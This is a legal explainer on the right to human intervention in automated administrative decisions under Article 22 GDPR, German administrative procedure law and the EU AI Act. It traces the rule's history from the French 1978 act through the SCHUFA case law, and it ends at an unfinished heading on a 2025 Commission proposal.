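# The right to human intervention in automated decisions: the GDPR, German administrative law and the EU AI Act

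## Automated decisions and administrative acts: the basic concepts

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes about a person without a human deciding, and that changes the person's legal position or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated administration, gives public broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration as examples. EU data protection law restricts such decisions. Where it allows them, it can entitle the person to human intervention, which means that someone at the responsible body reviews the case and has the power to change the result.

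When a German authority automates a decision, three bodies of law are relevant. Data protection law protects the person whose data the authority uses. Administrative procedure law governs how an authority reaches a binding decision and how the person can contest it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on those who build and use AI systems. The three developed separately, and their terminology differs.

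### Data protection: whose data, and who answers for them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on the use of information about people. Article 4 defines its terms. This section uses the Official Journal text that UODO, the Polish data protection authority, makes available. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (the data subject), such as a name, an identification number or location data. Processing covers practically anything done with data, including collecting, storing, consulting and erasing them.

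The controller is the body that decides why and how personal data is processed. In the cases discussed here, this is usually a public authority, such as a tax office or a city administration. A software company that runs a program on the authority's behalf is only a "processor", so the authority remains the controller even if it buys in the system. If a statute sets the purposes and means of the processing, it can also name the controller.

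Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, for instance their performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. It overlaps with automated decision-making, but either can occur without the other. A program that calculates a dog owner's tax from the number of dogs makes an automated decision without evaluating anything about the owner. Using a program to predict which benefit claimants are likely to give false information is profiling, even if an official then makes every decision.

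The GDPR binds German authorities directly because it is a regulation. Unlike an EU directive, which sets a result that each member state must write into its own statutes, a regulation applies as it stands. The closing formula of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's official title, makes it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A German tax office must therefore follow it just as it follows the German tax code, and a German statute cannot set it aside. National law can only add rules where the GDPR leaves room for them.

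Those spaces are large in the public sector. An authority that processes data to perform a public task needs a basis for that task in EU or national law, and cannot rely on its own "legitimate interests" as a company might. Article 22, the provision on automated decisions, also leaves room for national law. The Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains to the Irish public that such decisions are lawful only with the person's express consent, where a contract makes them necessary, or where EU or national law authorises them. Public authorities usually rely on an authorising law.

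The GDPR largely does not apply to police forces and prosecutors, because it excludes data processing by competent authorities to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A separate directive governs that processing.

The EU is renegotiating parts of the GDPR. The member state governments settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, but they still have to negotiate an agreement with the other EU institutions.

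### The administrative act

German authorities usually decide about people by means of an administrative act (*Verwaltungsakt*). In *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, Ludwigs and Velling (2023) trace the concept to the jurist Otto Mayer, who in 1895 described it as an official pronouncement that determines what is to be law for the subject in the individual case. The modern statutory definition keeps this core and defines an administrative act as an order, decision or other sovereign measure by which an authority regulates an individual case under public law, with direct legal effect on someone outside the authority.

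Each part of the definition narrows the concept. A notice that a household owes a certain fee is an administrative act, but a leaflet explaining the fee is not, because it settles nothing. A memo from one department to another is excluded because it has no effect outside the authority, and the statute behind the fee is excluded because it applies to everyone. The "general order", an act addressed to a group of people definable by general characteristics, is a borderline case. German lawyers put traffic lights in this category, so traffic lights are among the oldest examples of a machine issuing administrative acts on its own.

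An administrative act has two important consequences. First, it allows an authority to enforce a duty by compulsion, as Universität Greifswald's *Die Lehre vom Verwaltungsakt* explains, whereas a private creditor would first need a court judgment. Second, an act that nobody contests in time normally becomes final even if it was wrong, so a person who ignores a faulty payment notice may still have to pay.

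The general rules are in the Administrative Procedures Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, VwVfG), in force since the 1970s. Germany's sixteen states have their own versions, which either repeat the federal text almost word for word or refer to it, according to the Federal Interior Ministry's (BMI) introduction to the law, *Administrative Procedures Act* (1976). Taxes and social benefits have separate codes, the *Abgabenordnung* (AO) and the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X), because the responsible ministries insisted on keeping them. The legislature tries to keep the three laws consistent, so a change in one often appears in the others.

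### How much freedom the authority has

A statute that empowers an authority typically has the form "if these conditions are met, this consequence follows". It may leave the authority room for choice in the conditions, in the consequence, or in neither.

In a bound decision (*gebundene Entscheidung*), the law fixes the result once the facts are established. For example, if a city's fee table sets the price of a resident's parking permit, the clerk can neither raise nor waive it. Bound decisions lend themselves to automation, but some still require judgment because the statute attaches a fixed consequence to a vague condition, such as a "prevailing public interest". Only one answer is legally correct, and a court can review it in full, but somebody has to weigh the circumstances to find it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point to such conditions as cases where algorithms cannot make the decision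 even though it is bound.

Discretion (*Ermessen*) is an authority's freedom to choose the legal consequence. An authority that catches a restaurant owner breaking the conditions of a licence may be free to issue a warning, add new conditions or withdraw the licence. Under § 40 VwVfG (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), the authority must use its discretion for the purpose for which the law grants it and stay within the legal limits. Lawyers say that discretion has shrunk to zero when the circumstances leave only one lawful option.

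A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) concerns the legal conditions for a decision instead. The standard example is exam grading. An "adequate" answer is a legal condition for passing, but judging adequacy depends on the examiners' experience and on comparison with other candidates. A court will check whether the examiners followed the procedure, got the facts right and applied generally accepted standards, but it will not re-mark the paper.

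The Bundestag's Finance Committee used these distinctions in 2016, when parliament was preparing rules for administrative acts issued without an official. It reasoned that exercising discretion and assessing an individual situation both require a human act of will. This may have been true only because of the limits of computers at the time, but the reasoning shaped § 35a VwVfG, which permits fully automated acts only where a legal provision allows them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

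### The ordinary protections

German law protected people against faulty decisions long before it mentioned automation as a data protection problem. The authority must investigate the facts on its own initiative. Before it interferes with someone's rights, it must also give that person a hearing, a chance to comment on the facts that matter for the decision. The Bavarian text, *Art. 28 Anhörung Beteiligter*, lists exceptions, for example where delay would be dangerous. The federal act of 1976 added an exception for administrative acts issued "with the help of automatic devices". Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think the legislature should revise this exception now that technology has made it easier to hear people.

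The authority must also give reasons for a written or electronic act. It has to state the main facts and legal grounds for the decision and, if the decision is discretionary, the considerations on which it based its discretion, as *Art. 39 Begründung des Verwaltungsakts* sets out for Bavaria. Here too the federal act has an old exception, which one leading commentator calls dead law, for machine-assisted decisions where the circumstances make reasons unnecessary.

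A person who receives an administrative act can usually file an objection (*Widerspruch*) within one month, under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung (VwGO)* (2026), the Code of Administrative Court Procedure. The authority first reconsiders the act and corrects it if it finds the objection justified. If not, the next higher authority generally decides and must give reasons. The review covers whether the act was lawful and whether it was expedient, so the reviewer can replace a lawful but unwise choice with a better one. Statutes can abolish this stage for particular fields, in which case the person must go straight to court. Sections 68 to 73, which govern the objection procedure, assign the review to an authority but do not expressly require a human to carry it out.

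The last step is court action, which Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees to anyone whose rights a public authority violates. The time limit is again one month. The court annuls an unlawful act that infringes the claimant's rights, and in disputes over a sum of money it can set the correct amount itself. It reviews discretion more narrowly than the objection authority does, checking only whether the public authority overstepped the limits of its discretion or used it for the wrong purpose.

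An objection or court action normally suspends the act until the dispute is over. Public charges and costs are an exception, which matters here because authorities automate charges most readily. Someone who receives a mistaken fee notice may therefore have to pay before the dispute is resolved, unless the authority or a court suspends enforcement.

### Three places for a human

Suppose a city uses a program to handle applications for parking permits. It refuses a woman's application because the population register still shows her old address, although she moved into the zone two weeks ago. A human could become involved at three different points.

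An official could make the decision with the program's support. The program proposes a refusal, but the official notices the new tenancy agreement in the file and grants the woman her permit. German writers call the traditional arrangement partial automation. As Ludwigs and Velling describe it, officials establish the facts and a machine applies the rule to them. In full automation, the program also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. An act remains fully automated if human involvement leaves the content of the decision unchanged, for example when a clerk posts the letter. If the program passes an unusual case to an official for the final decision, that case is no longer fully automated.

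Whether an official must be present at this point is mainly a matter for administrative procedure law. An official's presence also affects whether Article 22 GDPR applies, since the article concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An official who is present may still add little, because people tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. An official who always accepts the proposal has in practice given up the discretion that the law grants.

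A human could also re-examine the case afterwards, at the woman's request. This is human intervention, and it is found mainly in data protection law. Article 22(3) GDPR lets the data subject demand it for certain automated decisions. The objection procedure in German law is related but older. Both start with one person's complaint about one result, and they are of little use to someone who does not know that they can complain or who misses the deadline.

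Finally, a human could supervise the system as a whole. An employee who monitors the refusal figures might notice that they jump at the start of each month, when many people move, and find that the register data reach the program ten days late. The AI Act mainly deals with this kind of supervision, which it calls human oversight and requires for high-risk AI systems. Organisations have a duty to provide it, but the woman has no personal claim to it. The overseer may also be able to override a single result, so oversight partly overlaps with re-examination. However, her complaint gets her a permit without fixing the late data for the next applicant, and an employee may repair the data feed without ever learning of her case.

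### Fixed rules and learned patterns

The kind of program determines what a human can do at any of these points. In a fixed-rule program, people have written down every step, such as "if the address lies in the zone and the applicant has a car registered there, issue the permit". The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who can read the code can trace how it reached a result. A mistake is a wrong line of code or a wrong entry in the data, and once somebody has found it, the program can apply the correction to every similar case.

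A system that learns from data gets its decision rule from training rather than from a programmer. Developers supply examples, such as several years of past applications and their outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it reproduces the patterns in them. Some systems keep adjusting as new cases come in. Learning systems can pick up regularities that no programmer would have thought of, including the habits and errors of the officials who decided the old cases. Ludwigs and Velling note that such systems can reach unexpected solutions, and that it is far harder to reconstruct afterwards how they reached them. This makes the duty to give reasons difficult to meet, because the authority can report the system's result but may be unable to say which facts led to it.

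German lawyers often call fixed-rule programs "deterministic", meaning that they do not develop further on their own. The word can mislead, because a trained system may also return the same output for the same input every time once its developers have frozen it. Its rule still came from the data rather than from a legislator or an official.

In 2023 Ludwigs and Velling wrote that German administration had not yet reached the stage of using self-learning algorithms. Three years later Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found that authorities still mainly used deterministic algorithms to make decisions, and that fully automated systems of any kind were rare. AI has advanced further in supporting roles. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, for example, has analysed language samples since 2017 to help determine where refugees come from. When AI is used in this way, an official still signs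 the decision, and the law's safeguards depend on how closely the official examines the system's output.

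## Origins of the rule, 1978 to 2016

Germany's procedural exceptions of 1976 relaxed the requirements for authorities that used automatic devices. France took a more cautious approach in its data protection act of 6 January 1978, which limited the decisions that courts, authorities and companies could base on a computer-generated profile of a person. Article 22 GDPR derives from that limit.

### The French act of 1978

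The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Under Article 2, a court may not base a decision that involves judging human behaviour on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. The rule is less strict for authorities and companies, which may use such processing for these decisions, but not as the sole basis ("seul fondement"). A welfare office could therefore consult a computer-generated profile of a claimant as long as something else also supported its decision.

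The restriction was narrow from the start. Article 2 did not affect a program that calculated a tax from a declared income, because the calculation involved no judgement of anyone's behaviour. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them, but the act did not entitle them to have an official reconsider their case.

According to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), an early analysis of the later European rule, less than a handful of countries copied the idea before 1995, including Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992.

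### Why the EU adopted it

The European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990. According to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022), France insisted on including the rule on automated decisions. The French government later told the Assemblée nationale that France had done much to inspire the Directive as a whole. The Commission's first draft stayed close to the French wording, but it dropped the stricter rule for courts and turned the prohibition into a right of the individual. It covered administrative and private decisions "involving an assessment of his conduct" that were based solely on an automated profile.

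Bygrave quotes two reasons the Commission gave for the rule. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, which they can no longer influence if a powerful institution decides solely on the basis of their "data shadow". In 1992 it warned that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result, which has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that this amounts to "abdicating his own responsibilities". The 1992 warning is an early description of what researchers now call automation bias.

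These reasons call for different remedies. Someone shut out of a decision needs a chance to put their side, whereas an official who trusts the computer too much has to become willing to disagree with it. The word "solely" fits the second problem badly, because an official who defers to the computer is still involved and the decision may look like a human one. The Commission tried to solve this by explaining that the draft prohibited "the strict application by the user" of the system's results. Its example was an employer who rejects an applicant purely because of a computerised psychological test. On Bygrave's similar reading of the final text, a decision that formally comes from a person is still solely automated if nobody actively assesses the result before it becomes the decision.

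Bygrave also sees a concern for human dignity behind the rule. On this view, a person can have reason to object to being judged by a machine even if it makes no mistake.

The member states negotiated for years. Their working party met almost every month in 1991, according to a list of drafting documents compiled by CIPIL, a law research centre at Cambridge. The list also includes comments from the Banking Federation in February 1993. Banks had good reason to take an interest, since the Commission had used lending to illustrate its draft. Its commentary said that a bank could approve loans on an automated score alone. If the score was negative, the bank had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by postponing its final answer until it had carried out a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This safeguard is close to what Article 22 now calls human intervention, but it appeared only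 in the commentary.

The Commission also rejected a request from the European Parliament to allow such decisions whenever the person consented. It argued that a job applicant is not on equal terms with an employer, so the applicant's consent is too weak a safeguard.

### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it produced legal effects or significantly affected them. The right applied only where the processing was intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

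There were two main exceptions. An organisation could make such a decision when entering into or performing a contract, provided that it granted the person's request or took suitable measures to protect their interests. A law could also authorise the decision if it laid down safeguards. The only safeguard the article named, as an example, was an arrangement allowing the person to put their point of view. Bygrave presumed that those responsible would have to take that view into account before making a final decision. The article did not expressly require this, and it did not mention human intervention.

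Article 12 added a right to know the logic involved in automated processing, at least where Article 15 applied. Bygrave concluded from this that organisations had to understand and document their systems so that they could explain them to others.

### Germany's version: § 6a BDSG

Germany missed the deadline of 24 October 1998 for writing the Directive into national law. The Bayerischer Landtag's *Gesetzentwurf der Staatsregierung zur Änderung des Bayerischen Datenschutzgesetzes* (2000) records that the Bavarian government had wanted to wait for the federal amendment so that state and federal law would match, but by April 2000 considered further delay indefensible. The federal amendment took effect on 23 May 2001, according to the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG) und anderer Gesetze* (2001).

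Germany inserted § 6a into the Federal Data Protection Act (*Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, BDSG), among the provisions that applied to both public authorities and companies. It followed the French model and wrote the rule as a prohibition. Thouvenin and colleagues report that Austria, Belgium and Finland did the same, while the United Kingdom gave people a right to object and Italy combined the two approaches.

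§ 6a prohibited basing a decision with legal consequences or a substantial adverse effect exclusively on automated processing that evaluated aspects of someone's personality. The prohibition did not apply if the person got what they had asked for in a contractual or other legal relationship. It also did not apply if the controller told the person that it had made an automated decision and protected their interests by suitable measures. Letting the person state their view counted as such a measure, and the controller then had to re-examine its decision. This duty went beyond the wording of the Directive and resembled the existing objection procedure in German administrative law. However, § 6a did not specify that a human had to re-examine the decision.

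The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* later added § 28b on credit scoring and § 28a on passing data to credit agencies. It also clarified that, under § 6a, a decision was exclusively automated in particular when no natural person had assessed its substance and decided on that basis.

### The 2014 judgment on credit scores

A credit score is a numerical estimate of how likely someone is to pay their debts. An agency calculates it and a lender uses it, so it was unclear which of them, if either, made an automated decision. The Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*), Germany's highest civil court, addressed this question on 28 January 2014 in case VI ZR 156/13.

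According to Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority (2014), the claimant had at first failed to get finance for a car because the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information about her. She wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. According to the law firm Hunton, the dispute was about how the formula weighted the factors and how SCHUFA formed the reference groups with which it compared her. The court dismissed her claim. SCHUFA had to disclose the personal data that went into the score, but could keep the weightings and reference groups secret as part of its formula.

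The claimant could not get around this by relying on the right to know the logic of automated decisions, because the court did not regard the score as a decision. SCHUFA calculated the probability, and the lender decided about the loan. In the court's view, scoring led to an automated decision only if the body responsible for the decision relied exclusively on the score, without examining the case further. If a human still had to make the decision on the basis of the score, § 6a did not apply.

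This reasoning follows the wording of § 6a, but it left rejected applicants in a difficult position because the lender, which made the decision, might not know the scoring formula. The agency knew the formula but had made no decision. An applicant would have needed evidence of the bank's internal process to show that the lender had simply followed the score. The Court of Justice of the EU superseded this approach on 7 December 2023. According to datenrecht.ch's *ECJ C-634/21*, it held that scoring falls under Article 22 GDPR where the score largely determines what the lender does.

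### Was Article 15 a dead letter?

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, call Article 15 "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented", a judgement they take from earlier work by Mendoza and Bygrave. The research project FIDIS found no case law on the article.

A few cases did arise. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) describes a French criminal case from 1998 in which investigators had used computers to compare a physiotherapist's treatments and fees with those of colleagues. France's highest court found no breach, because the comparison did not define anyone's profile or personality. In 2017 the French data protection authority, CNIL, objected to the national system for allocating university places and ordered meaningful human intervention. In January 2018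 its Italian counterpart imposed a €60,000 fine on a car-sharing company that set personalised prices according to customers' habits.

The description "rarely enforced" is therefore accurate, and the two regulators acted only when the GDPR was about to replace the Directive. The small number of cases does not show how many organisations complied voluntarily, or how many involved an employee in decisions only to avoid the rule.

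One explanation is that Article 15 applied only if every one of its conditions was met, which is why Bygrave compares the right to a house of cards. The article covered an automated analysis of a customer's payment history, but not a cash machine's refusal to pay out from an empty account, because the machine evaluated nothing personal about the customer. The automated refusal of a state pension on the basis of income and assets was a borderline case, although Bygrave thought there were solid grounds for including it. Courts and regulators offered little guidance on such questions.

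There was also less to enforce, because fully automated decisions of this kind still seemed far from widespread in 2000. Where a human took part, the organisation could argue that the article did not apply. Bygrave expected the article to matter more for companies than for authorities, because many countries already gave people broad rights of appeal against government decisions. This is plausible for Germany, where someone with a faulty benefit notice could usually file an objection without having to prove that a computer had evaluated their personality.

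### From the 2012 proposal to Article 22

The Commission presented its proposal for the GDPR on 25 January 2012, together with a separate directive for police and criminal justice (European Commission, *Protection of individuals with regard to the processing of personal data*, 2012). The provision on automated decisions, then Article 20, dealt with "measures based on profiling". It kept the main conditions of Article 15 but made two lasting changes. First, it allowed such measures on the basis of consent, which the Commission had rejected as a ground twenty years earlier. Second, it named the right to obtain human intervention as an example of a suitable safeguard in the contract exception, though an organisation could still choose a different one. This moved the idea behind the "flesh and blood" study from the commentary into the article itself.

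Much of the public argument was about profiling. Viviane Reding, the Commissioner in charge, wanted to extend the rules on automated decisions to profiling in general. A critic on CR-online, a German technology law site, questioned whether targeted advertising needed the same rules as a refusal of credit.

The European Parliament adopted its version on 12 March 2014 and made the provision a right to object to profiling. This version required the most human involvement. Profiling that led to measures with legal or similarly significant effects could not be based solely *or predominantly* on automated processing, and it had to include a human assessment with an explanation of the decision. "Predominantly" would have covered many cases in which an official formally decides but mostly follows the computer, which had worried the Commission in 1992.

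The member state governments, meeting in the Council, did not adopt that word. They returned to regulating automated individual decisions, as the 1995 Directive had, with profiling as one example. Human intervention had appeared in 2012 as an example of a safeguard. The Council's negotiating position of June 2015 made it a minimum requirement for decisions based on a contract or on consent. The controller had to provide "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. This wording became Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which the EU adopted on 27 April 2016.

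The final article was also wider than its predecessor in one respect. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna point out that a decision no longer has to involve an evaluation of personal aspects, so a fixed-rule program that profiles nobody can fall within Article 22. Thouvenin and colleagues find it hard to tell from the drafting history what the legislators intended, because the subject of the provision changed several times. They blame poor drafting for the continuing dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to exercise.

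For public authorities, the most important feature of Article 22 is that the minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) do not cover decisions authorised by law. For these decisions, Article 22(2)(b) requires only "suitable measures". The directive for police and criminal justice, adopted on the same day, is stricter. Its Article 11, as quoted by Lazcoz and de Hert, requires a law that authorises such decisions to provide at least the right to human intervention.

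## What Article 22 of the GDPR requires of public authorities

Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, has applied since May 2018. Its four paragraphs set out a rule, three exceptions, minimum safeguards for two of the exceptions, and a limit on the use of sensitive data.

### The rule

Article 22(1) is worded as a right of the data subject not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with or without profiling. It covers only decisions that have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

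In public administration, the legal effect is rarely in doubt. An administrative act by definition has a direct legal effect on someone outside the authority, so every fee notice, permit or refusal that a program issues meets this condition. Companies can dispute the condition more easily, because a personalised advertisement, for example, changes nobody's legal position and may not affect anyone seriously. Recital 71, the part of the GDPR's preamble that explains Article 22, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement as examples of decisions that are serious enough.

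The wording of Article 22 does not distinguish between favourable and unfavourable decisions. Taken literally, it covers a program that grants a family child benefit as well as one that refuses it. Germany's old § 6a BDSG exempted certain decisions that gave people what they had asked for, but Article 22 has no such exemption. The directive for police and criminal justice covers only *adverse* legal effects, so the EU legislators could have drawn the same distinction in Article 22.

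If an official makes a decision with a program's help, and the official's involvement is real, the decision is not "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply.

### Why authorities depend on an authorising law

Under paragraph 2, the rule does not apply if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract between the person and the controller, if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, or if the person has given explicit consent.

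The contract exception seldom helps an authority because an administrative act is one-sided. When a city decides on an application for a parking permit, for example, its decision takes effect whether or not the applicant agrees. The exception can apply when a city concludes a contract, such as a lease for a flat, but the automated decision must also be necessary for that contract. This is hard to show if the city's clerks made the same decisions by hand a year earlier.

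Consent is a weak basis for a different reason. Under recital 43 of the GDPR, consent is not valid where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, and public authorities are the recital's main example. Someone who needs housing benefit cannot apply for it elsewhere. The Commission had the same concern about job applicants in 1992. Consent is more plausible if the authority offers an automated fast track alongside its ordinary procedure and nobody loses out by choosing the ordinary one. The authority would have to keep both procedures, because people can withdraw their consent at any time. In Germany, consent would often not be enough, since § 35a VwVfG requires a legal provision for every fully automated act within its scope.

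Under the remaining exception, a law must authorise the automated decision itself, not merely the task behind it. A statute that requires cities to run a parking scheme and lets them collect residents' addresses gives them a basis for processing the data, but does not permit them to leave the decision to a program. Recital 71 refers to decisions "expressly" authorised by law and mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose. The Court of Justice of the EU held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring that a national law under paragraph 2(b) must also comply with the GDPR's general principles and its list of permitted grounds for processing. A parliament therefore cannot use the exception to legalise processing that the GDPR otherwise forbids.

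### Sensitive data

Paragraph 4 further restricts the use of data that Article 9 GDPR protects most strongly, such as data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and trade union membership. Even if one of the three exceptions applies, an automated decision may use these data only with the person's explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable measures to protect the person.

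This affects routine administrative work. Tax offices in most German states collect church tax together with income tax, so they need to know the taxpayer's religion. Offices that assess disabilities work with medical findings. Article 9 separately allows authorities to process health data where social security law makes this necessary, but that ground is not sufficient for automated decisions under Article 22(4). A law that lets a program decide on a disability allowance must therefore pursue a substantial public interest and be proportionate to it, even if the benefits office needs the data.

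### Prohibition or right?

Lawyers long disagreed about whether paragraph 1 forbids automated decisions or gives people a right that they have to invoke. Suppose that the city's parking permit program has no authorising law. If paragraph 1 is a prohibition, each of the program's decisions breaches the GDPR, even if nobody complains. If it only gives people a right to invoke, the city may run the program as long as an official decides the case of anyone who requests it.

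Thouvenin and colleagues reviewed the arguments in 2022 and concluded that paragraph 1 grants a right, although they found that most scholars read it as a prohibition. The wording supports their conclusion, since the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions all use the word "right". So does the article's position in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject. A ban on a type of processing would have fitted better in the chapter on principles, next to the restrictions on sensitive data.

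Thouvenin and colleagues also point to the duty to inform. Controllers must tell people about the existence of automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". If paragraph 1 prohibited these decisions, they argue, controllers would have to give notice of something they are not allowed to do. This is less convincing than the argument from the wording, because some automated decisions are lawful under the exceptions and people need to know about those. The reference to paragraph 1 can identify the kind of decision that the duty covers.

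The consent exception is the main textual argument for reading Article 22 as a prohibition. If people had to invoke the right, anyone willing to accept an automated decision could do nothing, and the exception for consent would be unnecessary. Thouvenin and colleagues call this a powerful argument even though it goes against their own conclusion. Recital 71 also supports this reading, because it lists the situations in which automated decisions "should be allowed".

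The Article 29 Working Party, in which the national data protection regulators cooperated before the GDPR, read Article 22 as a prohibition in its guidelines of February 2018. It compared Article 22 with Article 21, which gives people a right to object to certain processing and requires controllers to tell them about that right. Article 22 has no equivalent requirement, which would be odd if people had to object to be protected. Others supported the same reading by citing the directive for police and criminal justice, which expressly requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions. Thouvenin and colleagues reply that the directive is a special rule for that field, so the GDPR need not follow it.

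The purpose of Article 22 could support reading it either as a prohibition or as a right that the person affected must invoke. Supporters of a prohibition usually refer to the GDPR's high level of protection, and Thouvenin and colleagues rightly criticise them for not explaining why automated decisions in particular call for it. In administration, there is a practical reason for a prohibition: someone who receives a refusal may not know that a program decided the case, and a right that must be invoked does little for people who do not know it exists. However, a prohibition also applies to accurate decisions to which nobody objects.

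By 2021, one Austrian and two Dutch courts had described Article 22 as a prohibition, without giving reasons. The Court of Justice settled the question in the SCHUFA judgment, holding that paragraph 1 lays down a "prohibition in principle" that the person affected does not need to invoke. It relied on paragraph 2 and recital 71, under which automated decisions are lawful only in the listed cases. The Court did not discuss the arguments about the chapter heading or the duty to inform, but its interpretation binds authorities and courts throughout the EU.

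An authority must therefore have its legal basis in place before the program makes its first decision. Offering human intervention to everyone who asks does not make up for a missing law. German law exempts public authorities from GDPR fines, at least where they do not compete with companies, but the regulator can still order them to stop making automated decisions.

### The gap in paragraph 3

The minimum safeguards in paragraph 3, including human intervention "on the part of the controller", apply only to decisions based on a contract or consent. Paragraph 2(b) requires a law that authorises automated decisions to contain "suitable measures", but does not list any. Whether the woman can demand that an official look at her refusal therefore depends on how "suitable" is interpreted.

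There are good reasons not to read a requirement of human intervention into Article 22(2)(b). The legislators listed the cases to which paragraph 3 applies and left out decisions authorised by law. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because on the same day they adopted the directive for police and criminal justice, which does require authorising laws to provide for human intervention. The omission also makes some sense, because a parliament that authorises automated decisions can choose safeguards that fit the country's administrative procedure. Where decisions rest on contract or consent, the controller designs the safeguards and is often a company with an interest in keeping their cost down, so the EU sets a minimum. Germany already had the objection procedure and court review, and might reasonably have regarded these as suitable.

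The phrase "suitable measures" does not settle whether paragraph 2(b) requires human intervention. Paragraph 3 uses almost the same phrase and then adds the minimum rights, which include human intervention. One can argue that the phrase must have the same content in both paragraphs. But if "suitable measures" always included human intervention, the legislators would not have needed to add it in paragraph 3.

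Recital 71 better supports a requirement of human intervention. After describing all three exceptions, it calls for suitable safeguards "in any case" and includes human intervention among them. A recital cannot override the text of an article, so a court could not use it to delete the restriction in paragraph 3. But recitals can help interpret open terms, and this one helps interpret "suitable measures" in paragraph 2(b).

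The person's situation is another reason for human intervention. A customer who dislikes a bank's automated decision may be able to try another bank, but someone applying for a residence permit can only deal with one authority. It would be strange to protect the applicant less than the bank's customer, who has at least agreed to the contract. The comparison with the police directive can also be used to support human intervention, since it is hard to see why a suspect should be able to demand it when a benefit claimant cannot. Existing remedies only partly address this concern, because national law can abolish the objection procedure and a court is not part of the authority that made the decision.

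In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice took the broader view and stated, referring to recital 71, that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to challenge the decision. The law must also require suitable statistical procedures and precautions against errors and discrimination. Article 22(2)(b) therefore requires at least the same safeguards as Article 22(3).

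This statement has some weaknesses as a precedent. The Court made it while discussing a German provision on credit scoring that might have served as an authorising law, but its formal answer concerned only whether the credit score was a decision. The Court also did not explain why paragraph 3 leaves out authorising laws if the same rights apply to them anyway. A member state could therefore ask the Court to reconsider, but until then a national court is more likely to follow the judgment than the narrower reading of the text.

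### What a legislator should do

After this judgment, a legislator who omits human intervention takes a considerable risk. If the measures in the law are not suitable, the law does not meet the conditions of paragraph 2(b). The prohibition in paragraph 1 then applies, and every decision the program has made under that law loses its basis in the GDPR. The omission could affect thousands of notices, including those whose recipients had no reason to object.

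The safest course is to write the right to human intervention into the authorising law. The law should identify the decisions that the program may make and give the person a right to have the case re-examined by a human at the authority who has the power to change the result. A general reference to "appropriate safeguards" would only repeat the GDPR's wording, whereas Article 22(2)(b) requires the law to lay down the measures.

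Germany's existing objection procedure covers much of what the Court listed, but it is not available in every field. Its rules also do not expressly require a human reviewer, so an authority could in theory run the objection through the same program that made the decision. A German legislator who prefers to rely on this procedure could close both gaps with a sentence in the authorising law.

Article 23 GDPR permits national laws to restrict the rights in Article 22 for important public objectives. Such a restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of fundamental rights. A legislature that wanted to exclude human intervention altogether would have to meet these conditions, and saving staff costs is unlikely to be a sufficient justification.

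### Police and prosecutors

The directive for police and criminal justice has simpler rules. Its Article 11, as quoted by Thouvenin and colleagues, requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides at least human intervention as a safeguard. There is no exception for contract or consent, so a detainee's agreement to an automated risk assessment would not lift the prohibition.

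The same authority may be subject to both regimes. In Germany, the rules that implement the directive also cover the prosecution of minor administrative offences. A city therefore follows Article 22 GDPR when it decides on a resident's parking permit, but follows the national rules based on Article 11 of the directive when it fines the same resident for parking without one. The directive's text includes the minimum safeguard that applies to the fine, whereas the safeguard for the permit depends on the Court's interpretation of Article 22(2)(b).

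### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

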